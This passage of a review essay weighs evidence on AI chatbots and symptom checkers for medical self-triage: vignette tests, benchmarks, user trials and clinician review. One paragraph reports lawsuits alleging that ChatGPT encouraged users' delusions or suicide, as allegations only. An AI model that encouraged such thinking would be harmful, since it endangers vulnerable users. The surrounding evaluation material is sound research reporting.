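| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The LLMs sent nearly all non-emergency cases to a doctor, which was right for the middle group but wrong for people who could have stayed at home. In a test with equal numbers of the three kinds of case, these averages would give accuracies of 62% for symptom checkers, 57% for LLMs and 58% for lay people. The symptom checkers' advantage is small at best and may not be real, because the columns come from different studies with different cases. Only one of the 19 studies tested all three on the same cases. The LLMs were mostly GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced.

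The average lay person correctly identifies 68% of emergencies, which is a useful benchmark for these tools. A tool that identifies fewer emergencies than its users would on their own could make them less safe, even if it is more accurate overall.

### How many emergencies a test needs

In *Interactive Evaluation of an Adaptive-Questioning Symptom Checker Using Standardized Clinical Vignettes*, Madda and Kondru (2025) used Semigran and colleagues' 45 vignettes to test CareRoute, which chooses each question based on the answers so far. The tool started with only the main complaint, and an evaluator answered its questions from the vignette. This is a better test than entering the whole case, because CareRoute had to find the facts itself. It collected a median of 67% of each vignette's relevant details. Its triage advice was right in 40 of 45 cases (88.9%), and it undertriaged none of the emergencies.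 It asked a median of 19 questions overall and ten in emergencies.

That perfect score on emergencies covers just 15 cases. If a tool misses a share $p$ of all emergencies, the chance that it misses none of $n$ independent ones is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A tool that misses 5% of emergencies has a $0.95^{60}$ chance, or 4.6%, of catching all 60 emergencies in a test. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score on 60 emergencies therefore rules out only miss rates above about 5%. The table gives this upper limit on the miss rate for other test sizes.

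| Emergencies tested, none missed | Highest miss rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a tool misses no emergencies in a test, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of emergencies tested. One miss among 60 emergencies raises the limit from 4.9% to nearly 8%. CareRoute's result is compatible with a miss rate of one emergency in six. The vignettes have also been public for a decade, so developers may have tuned their tools to them, and language models' training data may include them.

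The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Running one emergency vignette 16 times with small changes shows how stable the advice is, but it doesn't produce 16 independent cases.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began the test that Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) describe in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The team wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included test results and examination findings. They ran each of the 60 versions in 16 variations, which produced 960 responses. The variations changed the patient's race and sex, added or left out a remark from a friend or relative, and added or left out an obstacle to care, such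 as a lack of insurance.

Three physicians on the team set the correct answers with the help of clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring urgency levels. The table covers the other half, for which they accepted only one.

| Right advice | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% |
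| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor to 83 of the 128 people who could have stayed at home, but sent none of them to an emergency department. In a result that made headlines, it undertriaged 33 of the 64 emergencies (52%), recommending care within 24 to 48 hours.

The 64 responses came from four vignettes, two versions each of an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses (52% of responses were misses). The model's explanations described the man's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but gave it less weight because he could still speak in full sentences. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the model sent every patient to the emergency department. Across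 both sets, it missed 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because the first is based on only two scenarios and the second on six. In this test, the tool recognised textbook emergencies but struggled when the danger lay in how the illness might develop.

Remarks from friends and relatives clearly can sway the model's advice, but the test gives much weaker evidence that they usually make it less cautious. In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses when the patient passed on such a remark and in 3.3% when there was none. Some remarks were false alarms and others were false reassurance, and of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. With a remark, 30 of the 32 shifted answers stayed within the acceptable range. In cases with one right answer, the remarks had no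 significant effect.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a fault in the banner that directs people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms and history, and in none when normal blood tests were added. It appeared in four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. Objections to single-message tests don't apply here, because a crisis banner should appear after the first message.

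### Could it ask a question?

ChatGPT Health couldn't ask questions in this test because the prompt required it to choose one of the four levels, even if it would normally have asked for more information first. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company designed the tool for ongoing conversations, not a single prompt and response, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* The trade publication DHInsights reports that the researchers acknowledged this but pointed out that their vignettes gave the model clear, standardised information. In the paper, they argue that real users leave things out, so the tool is unlikely to do better with them. That argument is reasonable for somebody who sends one message and acts on the reply, but less convincing for a conversation, where a follow-up question might bring out what the first message omitted.

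To measure the effect of format, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the basic version of all 60 vignettes through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording of the case and the form of the answer (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*). These are the results for the same four emergency vignettes.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
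|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four levels | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | One of four levels | 21% |

The models were no less safe when they could write freely. Typical free-text answers told the person with suspected ketoacidosis to be seen the same day, to check their glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if these were high or they couldn't check. Two language models then had to sort this advice into one of the four levels, and they often chose "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all the vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care depend on something the model didn't know yet, and 37% asked the patient a question. Conditional advice is less safe than a plain instruction to go, because a frightened person may not read as far as the condition,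 but it is still much better than advice to wait two days.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question the answer treated as correct for the asthma case. The physician on their team didn't think that a patient who can speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler must go to the emergency department. Three doctors working from guidelines had judged otherwise, but this one case accounted for most of the missed emergencies behind the 52% figure. The re-run used only the basic version of each vignette. ChatGPT Health missed 25% of emergencies on those versions, so the 17% for newer models should be compared with 25%, not 52%.

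A different explanation is that ChatGPT Health's threshold for sending people to hospital was too high. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked models how likely it was that each patient needed emergency care and, separately, what the patient should do. All the models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, ranked the cases well, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99. They differed in how they turned those probabilities into advice. GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to hospital. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the others.

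The researchers then wrote the weighting of harms from the chest pain example into a prompt, telling GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. The threshold doesn't fully explain the missed emergencies, since ChatGPT Health caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. Nobody can determine why, because the version tested in January is no longer available. The newer models' high scores come from the same two emergencies.

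OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, did better on emergencies in the same 960 prompts. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that it undertriaged 12.5% of emergencies and that remarks from friends and relatives made no difference. It advised seeing a doctor in 68% of the cases that could have been managed at home. All the emergencies it undertriaged were in vignettes without test results, where the rate was 25%, and people at home usually have no test results. It declined to give a triage level in 65 of the 960 responses, all for mild cases with symptoms only, so most of these refusals probably did little harm.

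Newer models still miss some serious cases outside this set of vignettes. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. With only 50 responses, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, rather than the 8% observed. A model's stated confidence doesn't help find the misses. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 responses that rated an emergency too low, and the chatbot stated high confidence in all of them.

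### Testing whether a model asks in time

To test whether a model asks questions when it should, researchers have to reveal the case in stages. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) does this with cases built from real consultations and from patients' messages to doctors. The model receives up to three messages from a patient, and after each one it should ask for information, advise self-care, recommend seeing a doctor or urge immediate care. If the patient writes "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", the model should ask what else is happening and briefly warn about danger signs.

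One study tested 11 models at 269 points in patient conversations. When the right step was to ask a question, only 19% of responses asked one. This rose to 33.5% when the models were instructed to be brief, safe and clear about what to do. Most of the responses that didn't ask a question went straight to recommending a doctor. With the same instruction, the models gave the right advice on a patient's last message 74% of the time, but they were right at every stage in only 35% of cases. A test that presents the complete case at once would miss the errors at earlier stages.

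Reducing one kind of error often increased another. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed only 9.8% of the urgent cases, but it recommended seeing a doctor in 57% of the cases where it should have asked a question or advised self-care. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medicine, missed 57% of the urgent cases.

The answers in CARE-Bench are less authoritative than a physician panel's. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases, a doctoral student in public health checked those flagged as doubtful, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. GPT-5.5 also sorted the models' replies into the four actions, and two human reviewers agreed with it on 95% and 85% of a sample. The patient's next message is the same whatever the model asks, so the test shows whether a model asks a question but not whether the question is good.

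### Verily's test of its own assistant

Verily's Personal Health Assistant, a chatbot for adults that ran on GPT-5.4 mini in this test, held a full conversation with a simulated patient in each of the 772 cases. The physicians on the panel read the whole vignette, but the assistant was given only some background medical history and had to get the rest from the conversation, so failing to ask a question could count against it.

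Patwardhan and colleagues, who work for Verily, fixed the version of the tool and set a limit on the rate of each kind of error before they ran the test. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the data), rather than the observed rate, had to fall below the limit.

| Error | Cases | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case sent to less urgent care | 28 of 406 | 6.9% | 4.6% to 9.8% | 5% | Failed |
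| Non-urgent case told to use self-care | 56 of 305 | 18.4% | 14.2% to 23.2% | 15% | Failed |
| Advice more urgent than necessary | 40 of 364 | 11.0% | 8.0% to 14.7% | 30% | Passed |

Under this rule, the assistant could have missed at most about 11 of the 406 urgent cases (2.7%) and still passed. A rule based on the observed rate would have allowed 20. The stricter rule is right for a safety limit because a small test doesn't make it easier to pass. With 60 urgent cases, an assistant that missed none would still fail, since the upper end of the two-sided interval would be about 6%.

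Most of the misses were in cases where the physicians disagreed. The assistant undertriaged 3 of the 312 urgent cases on which all five physicians agreed (1%), but 25 of the other 94 (27%). Resolving ties towards the less urgent level lowered the overall rate only to 5.6%, which still failed. The gap is partly reassuring, since many of the 94 were debatable, but people with a borderline emergency need a tool more than people with an obvious one.

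The overtriage result depends on the mix of cases. The assistant sent 23 of the 59 self-care patients (39%) to a doctor, but gave over-urgent advice to only 17 of the 305 non-urgent ones (6%). If half of the combined group had needed only self-care, the overtriage rate would have been about 22% instead of 11%. The assistant would still have passed, but by a much smaller margin.

The team had to use judgement in setting the limits because no agreed standard exists for remote advice to adults. They adapted figures from related fields, including trauma care. Like Ramaswamy and colleagues, they didn't give the cases to lay people, so neither test shows whether the tool makes better decisions than its users would alone. It is still unusual for a developer to publish a failed test, and doing so is useful. The team concluded that the assistant needs further work on undertriage and then a study with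 real users before wider clinical use.

### Who is missing from the test sets

Verily's tool is for adults, and the team removed the few cases that involved children. The ChatGPT Health researchers said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that they still planned to test children's care, medication safety and languages other than English. The language gap is significant, since *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese vignettes, found that a general-purpose model repeatedly failed to give urgent advice in response to danger signs, whichever kind of person it was addressing.

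Vignettes also leave out people who describe their symptoms badly, although 36% of adults in a US survey cited by Hua and colleagues had basic or below-basic health literacy. Kopka and Feufel say that current evaluations don't specifically include unusual forms of common emergencies either, partly because it is hard to establish a reliable correct answer for such cases. Studies that recruit in emergency departments, by contrast, leave out people who were right to stay at home.

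A test can include a group but have too few cases to show whether the tool is safe for that group. Ramaswamy and colleagues found undertriage in 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, and reported no significant effect of race. But their data are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less undertriage for Black patients to 14 points more. To rule out a miss rate above 5% for children, a team needs about 60 children's emergencies without a single miss, and about 60 more for every other group it wants to make the same claim about. Verily's 406 urgent cases would be enough for only six groups, and only if the tool missed none of the cases.

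## What people do with the result

Even if a questionnaire asks good questions and reaches the right conclusion, the person may stay at home when they should go to hospital. A few studies have examined what ordinary people decide after using these tools.

### The Oxford trial

The best known of these studies, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024 and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. Three doctors had written the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from looking after yourself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their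 choice.

The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each talked to a different chatbot, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 answers. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

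| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On their own, the three models named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. But participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%.

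No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group on the level of care. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot groups' odds of naming a relevant condition, and named one in about 47% of its answers. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

The level of care matters more for safety than the result that made the headlines, the fall from 95% to under 35%. The models weren't very good at recommending the right level to begin with. A participant who copied the average model's advice exactly would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

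### Where the information got lost

Part of the loss came from participants leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important symptoms. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The American Academy of Family Physicians, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), concluded that chatbots need to get much better at asking about facts that patients don't know are relevant.

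The rest of the loss happened when participants used the models' suggestions. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, and participants then listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were right. That is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Some participants judged by tone, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The second loss is the harder one to repair. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and participants named one in about half as many. Suppose better questions had raised the 69% to the 95% that the models achieved alone, and participants had still kept only half. They would have reached about 47%, the same as people with a search engine. (This is a rough calculation, since some participants will have thought of a condition that the model never mentioned.)

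Two people with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. The model told one to rest in a dark room, drink water and consider a painkiller. It told the other, who had also written that the headache came on suddenly, to go to the emergency room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Sudden onset is an important clue, but a stiff neck and trouble with light should have prompted a warning even without it.

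The participants were paid £2.25 to read a script and weren't ill themselves, and some probably typed as little as they could. Someone in real pain has more reason to describe it fully, though they may also be frightened or confused. The scenarios covered common conditions, so the results could differ for rare ones.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did well on different scenarios. MedClarify and Verily's assistant may therefore do much worse with real users than in their tests.

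### Trials since then

All three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and far stronger ones have replaced them. There is still very little evidence on whether people make better decisions with the newer ones. A Chinese trial comparing the chatbot DeepSeek with a search engine in 6,360 participants finished in July 2025, according to its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025), but its results don't seem to be out yet. The SymptomAI study used a later model and people with real symptoms, but every participant got some version of the agent, so it can't show how they would have done without it.

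*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a German trial, suggests that a traditional symptom checker may help people more than a chatbot does. Each of 600 participants received one of 27 cases that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then saw advice from either Ada, a symptom checker, or ChatGPT and chose again.

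| Advice from | Right before the advice | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Participants saw only a screen with the result and didn't talk to either tool, so a bad conversation can't explain why ChatGPT failed to help. Research staff entered the cases into Ada carefully, which probably made it look more accurate than it would be in ordinary use. The team also picked Ada because it was one of the most accurate tools in earlier studies. Ada was right in 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%, and its users were not much less accurate.

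Interviews with 24 other people suggest some reasons why advice fails to change minds. Some complained that the answers were generic or that there was too much to take in. Others accepted a recommendation because it fitted what they already believed. When the advice contradicted their own view, they tended to decide to see a doctor.

### Ada in a Portuguese hospital network

These trials measured what people said they would do in an imagined situation. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) reports on ESSENCE, a study of people who were worried about their own symptoms and used Ada in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network. The researchers asked users where they planned to seek care before the assessment and again after reading its report. They then checked CUF's records for the next 14 days and emailed anyone who hadn't turned up.

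Three senior doctors later judged what level of care each person who visited CUF had needed. Their verdicts for people who didn't go to the emergency department were as follows.

| | Appropriate |
|---|---|
| Plan before the assessment | 30.0% |
| Plan after the assessment | 35.3% |
| What the person did | 64.4% |

Little of the last figure can be attributed to Ada's report. The app asked for the second plan before it showed any links for booking an appointment, so only the rise from 30.0% to 35.3% came straight after the report. The larger rise came later, when people could book a video call or a same-day appointment with a family doctor, and when some illnesses had got better or worse. Cotte and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the convenient links.

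"Appropriate" here probably refers more to efficiency than to safety. Half of the people whose behaviour the team could trace had planned to see a specialist, but 30% did, while the share who saw a family doctor rose from 16% to 42%. This shift saves money and specialists' time, but it doesn't show that anyone avoided harm. The doctors on the panel also worked from the notes of the visit, so they could presumably tell where the person had gone, which may have made them more likely to approve of that choice.

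The study has larger weaknesses. It had no control group, so it can't separate the app's effect from changes of plan that people would have made anyway. Of the 33,746 people invited through CUF's app, 1,470 (4%) completed every step, including a final step of sharing the report with a CUF doctor. Few people who mean to stay at home would do that. The team only knows what 721 of the 1,470 did. Ada is the registered sponsor, and six of the 11 authors work there. One of those six ran the statistical analysis, although a statistician at CUF audited it.

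Of the 717 people whose plan and behaviour were both known, 96 had planned to go to an emergency department and 152 went. The paper's discussion nevertheless lists fewer emergency visits among the benefits. Some of the increase may come from how the team collected its data. CUF's records captured everyone who came to its emergency departments, but people who stayed at home were counted only if they answered an email.

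The paper's summary also reports that 93% of a group who had planned an emergency visit were right to avoid it, a figure based on 29 people. Of the 96 who had planned to go, 37 did something else, and 29 of those saw a CUF doctor whose notes the panel could judge. In 27 cases the panel agreed that emergency care wasn't necessary. Of the other two people, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected broken wrist, and Ada had advised both to seek emergency care. The 29 don't include anyone whom the app wrongly persuaded to stay at home and who never saw a CUF doctor.

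### False reassurance and delay

The most serious fear is that someone with a dangerous illness will delay getting care because a tool said they could wait. Tools do give such advice, as the ChatGPT Health test showed with asthma and diabetic emergencies, but there is much less evidence on whether people follow it. In the Oxford trial, chatbot users underestimated urgency, but so did the control group, and the users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 leaned slightly towards more urgent care. Cotte and colleagues reported that Ada's advice in the German trial raised the share of emergencies people recognised by 29% and didn't increase undertriage.

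In ESSENCE, five of the 207 people who chose less urgent care than they had planned later needed observation in an emergency department, for problems such as worsening jaundice and complications of tonsillitis. The paper compares this 2.4% with the 9.8% of people who went straight to an emergency department and had to come back, but the second group was sicker from the start. Most of the 207 had never planned an emergency visit and had only switched from, for example, a specialist to a family doctor. CUF's records also don't include admissions to public hospitals, where many of its patients go because a private admission requires a large deposit.

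None of this rules out a small number of deaths or serious injuries. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 2 in 1,000 people with new symptoms dangerously delay seeking care without a tool, and 3 in 1,000 do so with one. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No trial of these tools has come near that size, so the lack of measured harm is weak evidence against rare harms. John Mafi, a primary care physician at UCLA Health quoted in Advisory Board (2026), wants a controlled trial before companies release tools that make life-affecting decisions.

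People often mistake wrong answers for evidence of delayed treatment. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study in which experts and lay people both judged only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers to be correct. That study didn't measure whether anyone was misdiagnosed or treated late as a result.

### Needless visits

Cautious tools could crowd waiting rooms with people who don't need to be there. This is a particular concern with chatbots, which tell most people who could stay at home to see a doctor. Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that chatbot users rated their cases as more urgent than the control group did, but they still want health services to watch for crowding as more people use chatbots.

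In ESSENCE, the panel judged 95 of 132 emergency visits (72%) appropriate and the other 37 unnecessary. The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how many of the 37 would have happened anyway. Of the 95 appropriate visits, 54 were by people who hadn't planned to seek emergency care. So even if Ada caused the rise in emergency visits, much of it may have been useful.

Some evidence suggests that a good tool can also keep people at home. Cotte and colleagues report that Ada's advice in the German trial raised the share of self-care cases that people recognised from 13.1% to 36.9%. Among all users who completed an assessment in CUF's app, the share planning to look after themselves rose from 13.7% to 16.9%. But the German trial used imagined cases, and the CUF figures are stated plans, which can be a weak guide to what people do. In ESSENCE, only 45% of participants did what they had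 said they would do after reading the report.

### Health anxiety

A list of possible diseases might make someone with a headache fear a brain tumour, as search engines are reputed to do. The best test so far is a randomised trial in Berlin, *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 442 people with less urgent complaints in two emergency departments and an emergency practice. Half used Ada on a tablet before seeing the doctor.

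Among the 199 patients who rated their anxiety before and after using Ada, the average rating fell by 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, a drop that could be due to chance. Anxiety rose by more than five points in 18% of these patients and fell by more than five in 26%. After seeing the doctor, about a fifth of patients were more anxious than at the start, whether or not they had used Ada.

This is fairly reassuring for people who are about to see a doctor. It is weaker evidence about people alone at home, who have no one to ask about the diseases listed. The trial also had too few experienced users to analyse separately, and it couldn't show whether people who already worry a lot about their health react differently.

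### Medicines

People may also treat themselves because of a result, or stop a treatment they need. Almost nothing is known about how often this happens. Participants in the Oxford and German trials answered questions about the level of care but none about medicines. ESSENCE put managing at home and consulting a pharmacist in one category and didn't record what people took. In every study described here, the person who is tired all the time and asks about supplements would count as having chosen self-care if they bought iron tablets, even if they felt no better for months and never had the blood test that would find the thyroid problem.

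The most serious accusations come from several families who have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a relative's delusions or suicide. OpenAI has said that it is strengthening its safeguards for people in distress. The lawsuits concern a general chatbot that people use for far more than checking symptoms. Even if a court accepted every allegation, the cases would show that such harm happens, but not how often.

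### Arriving with a diagnosis

Doctors worry about patients who have already decided what is wrong with them. Many of these patients will be mistaken, since most positive screening results for an uncommon condition are false. Schmieding and colleagues asked the Berlin doctors whether patients had questioned their authority. The doctors reported this for 2 of 188 patients who had used Ada and 4 of 184 who had not used it.

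Patients' satisfaction with the conversation averaged 78.5 out of 100 with Ada and 80.8 without. The team had decided in advance that a difference of five points would matter. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6.3 points worse to 1.1 points better with Ada, which rules out an improvement of five points but not a loss of five. At one of the three sites, patients who had used Ada were 11 points less satisfied. Yet 40% of Ada's users thought it had improved the conversation and 2% thought it had made it worse, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask users whether an app helped them.

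The Berlin trial excluded anyone who already knew what their complaint was or had looked it up in a symptom checker, and the participants had only a few minutes with the result before the doctor came in. Its findings therefore don't cover someone who took an ADHD test online last year, joined a forum and has since attributed their everyday forgetfulness to ADHD. The doctors read Ada's report for 60% of the patients who had one. They mostly rated it neither helpful nor unhelpful for tasks such as taking a history or making a diagnosis, though they called it helpful more often than unhelpful.

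One way to lower this risk is to have people bring questions to their appointment instead of a diagnosis. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested this at Google with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their agent asks about the coming appointment, explains what is likely to happen and lists things to raise. They compared it with the same model given minimal instructions, in 866 conversations with 802 US adults. Afterwards, 73.8% of people who had used the agent felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the others.

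The study had no comparison group without AI, and participants completed a survey for only 460 of the conversations. Clinicians rated some of the conversations, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants' own, so feeling prepared may be weak evidence of being prepared. The team invited participants to a second survey after two weeks, but the responses cover only 95 conversations. It is still unclear whether the appointments went any better.

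### The argument from access

The case for self-assessment starts from the fact that people who couldn't use it often wouldn't see a doctor instead. An appointment can cost money or a day's pay, or take weeks to get. Tan and colleagues put a routine primary care visit at 15 to 20 minutes in the United States and at ten or less in Britain and Japan. Even CUF, a wealthy private network, offers no family doctor in person from Saturday afternoon until Monday. A person with stomach pain on a Saturday night can go to an emergency department, wait, or answer a questionnaire on a phone.

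For that person, a tool only has to beat their own judgement, not match a doctor's, and lay people choose the right level of care only about half to 60% of the time. In the German trial, Ada's advice raised the share of right decisions by 11 percentage points, or 113 more for every 1,000 people, at almost no cost per person. Some people will never seek care unless something prompts them to. If Ada sent even a few of the 54 people in ESSENCE to emergency care that they needed and hadn't planned to seek, it helped people no doctor could have helped, because they weren't going to ask one. Waiting for perfect evidence also harms people, mostly those who can't get an appointment.

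This is a strong argument, and I think the replies to it narrow it more than they defeat it.

 

People without a chatbot usually have other sources of information. Most of the Oxford control group had a search engine and the NHS website, both free and available at night. The group chose the right level of care as often as the chatbot users and was better at naming the condition. Based on the German evidence, access is therefore a stronger argument for Ada than for the chatbots of 2024.

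A tool also can't examine anyone or write a prescription. In ESSENCE, about three quarters of people got advice from Ada to see a primary care doctor, and another 13% got advice to seek emergency care. This advice is sensible, but it does little for someone who used the app because they couldn't afford a doctor.

The evidence of benefit comes mostly from people who could get care. CUF's patients could book appointments with a tap, and their behaviour improved far more than their plans had. Cotte and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to public systems with long waits. Tan and colleagues excluded people with known mental health disorders, people with sexually transmitted infections and pregnant women. Many people in these groups have good reasons to consult a phone before a person.

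Mistakes also do more harm where nobody is there to catch them. An insured patient whom an app wrongly reassures may mention the symptom at the next check-up, but someone without a doctor has no check-up at which to mention it. *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*, in Public Health Post, similarly argues that a confident answer, even a wrong one, can become a shortcut when care is limited or costly. The same error rate can therefore do the most harm to people with little access to care, the group the argument is about.

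A trial could settle much of this. It would recruit people who have new symptoms and no regular doctor, randomly give them either the tool or a link to a good public health website, and follow everyone, including those who stay at home, through hospital and pharmacy records for a few months.

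## Clinical review, regulation and monitoring after release

Developers can lower the risk of harm from wrong results by having a clinician check each result before the user acts on it, and by following up to learn what happened to users. Whether the law requires either step depends largely on how the developers describe their product.

### A doctor who approves every result

AMIE is an LLM-based Google system that interviews patients. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version that is not allowed to tell patients anything about their own diagnosis or treatment. It takes the history, while a second program checks each reply for medical advice and rewrites any reply that contains it. AMIE then drafts a case note and a message to the patient. A primary care doctor reads both alongside the transcript, edits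 them, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios and went through each one three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human interviewers weren't allowed to give advice. The reviewing doctors didn't know which interviewer had done each interview.

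| Interviewer | Correct diagnosis first | Cases in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 82% | 4 of 60 |
| Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | 63% | 10 of 60 |
| Early-career doctor | 53% | 12 of 60 |

Reviewers' edits made the list of diagnoses worse in 13 of AMIE's 60 cases. Review helped more when the draft was weaker, since a good draft was easier to make worse than to improve. Reviewers often usefully added advice to seek more urgent care, but independent doctors approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of AMIE's cases. The clinicians were also working in an unfamiliar way, which the team thinks led the study to underestimate their ability.

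A reviewer can't easily notice that a question is missing. AMIE covered 64% of the danger signs on the examiners' checklists, more than either human group, but the other 36% don't appear in the transcripts. Although AMIE was not allowed to give individual medical advice, raters found such advice in six of its 60 conversations.

Reviewing a case took about 60% as long as a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. One doctor could therefore look after about 1.7 times as many patients, which is useful but far from enough for a free app with millions of users.

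### Reviewing only some of the results

Reviewing only the urgent or doubtful cases saves time but can leave emergencies undetected. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 people use a tool and 20 of them have an emergency. The tool marks 115 people as urgent, including 15 of the 20. At five minutes each, a nurse can check those 115 in under ten hours, compared with 83 hours for everyone. The nurse can correct the false alarms, but not the five missed emergencies, because nobody reviews the 885 people whom the tool called mild.

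Sending uncertain cases to a clinician works better if the tool is uncertain about the cases it is likely to get wrong. Canvas Dx does something similar when it declines to give a result. Language models seem less suited to this. In the psychiatric triage test, chatbots were highly confident in all 23 of the emergencies they underrated, so a rule based on stated confidence would have sent none of those to a clinician. A team that cannot review every result should at least check a random sample of the mild ones. In the example, a 10% sample would include at least one of the five missed emergencies about 41% of the time, too late to help most of the patients but early enough to reveal a problem.

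### Handing over to a booked appointment

A tool can also give its result directly to someone who is about to see a doctor. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tried this with AMIE and 100 patients at a Boston clinic in 2025. Each patient talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and at the end AMIE suggested possible diagnoses to discuss. The doctor received the transcript and a summary.

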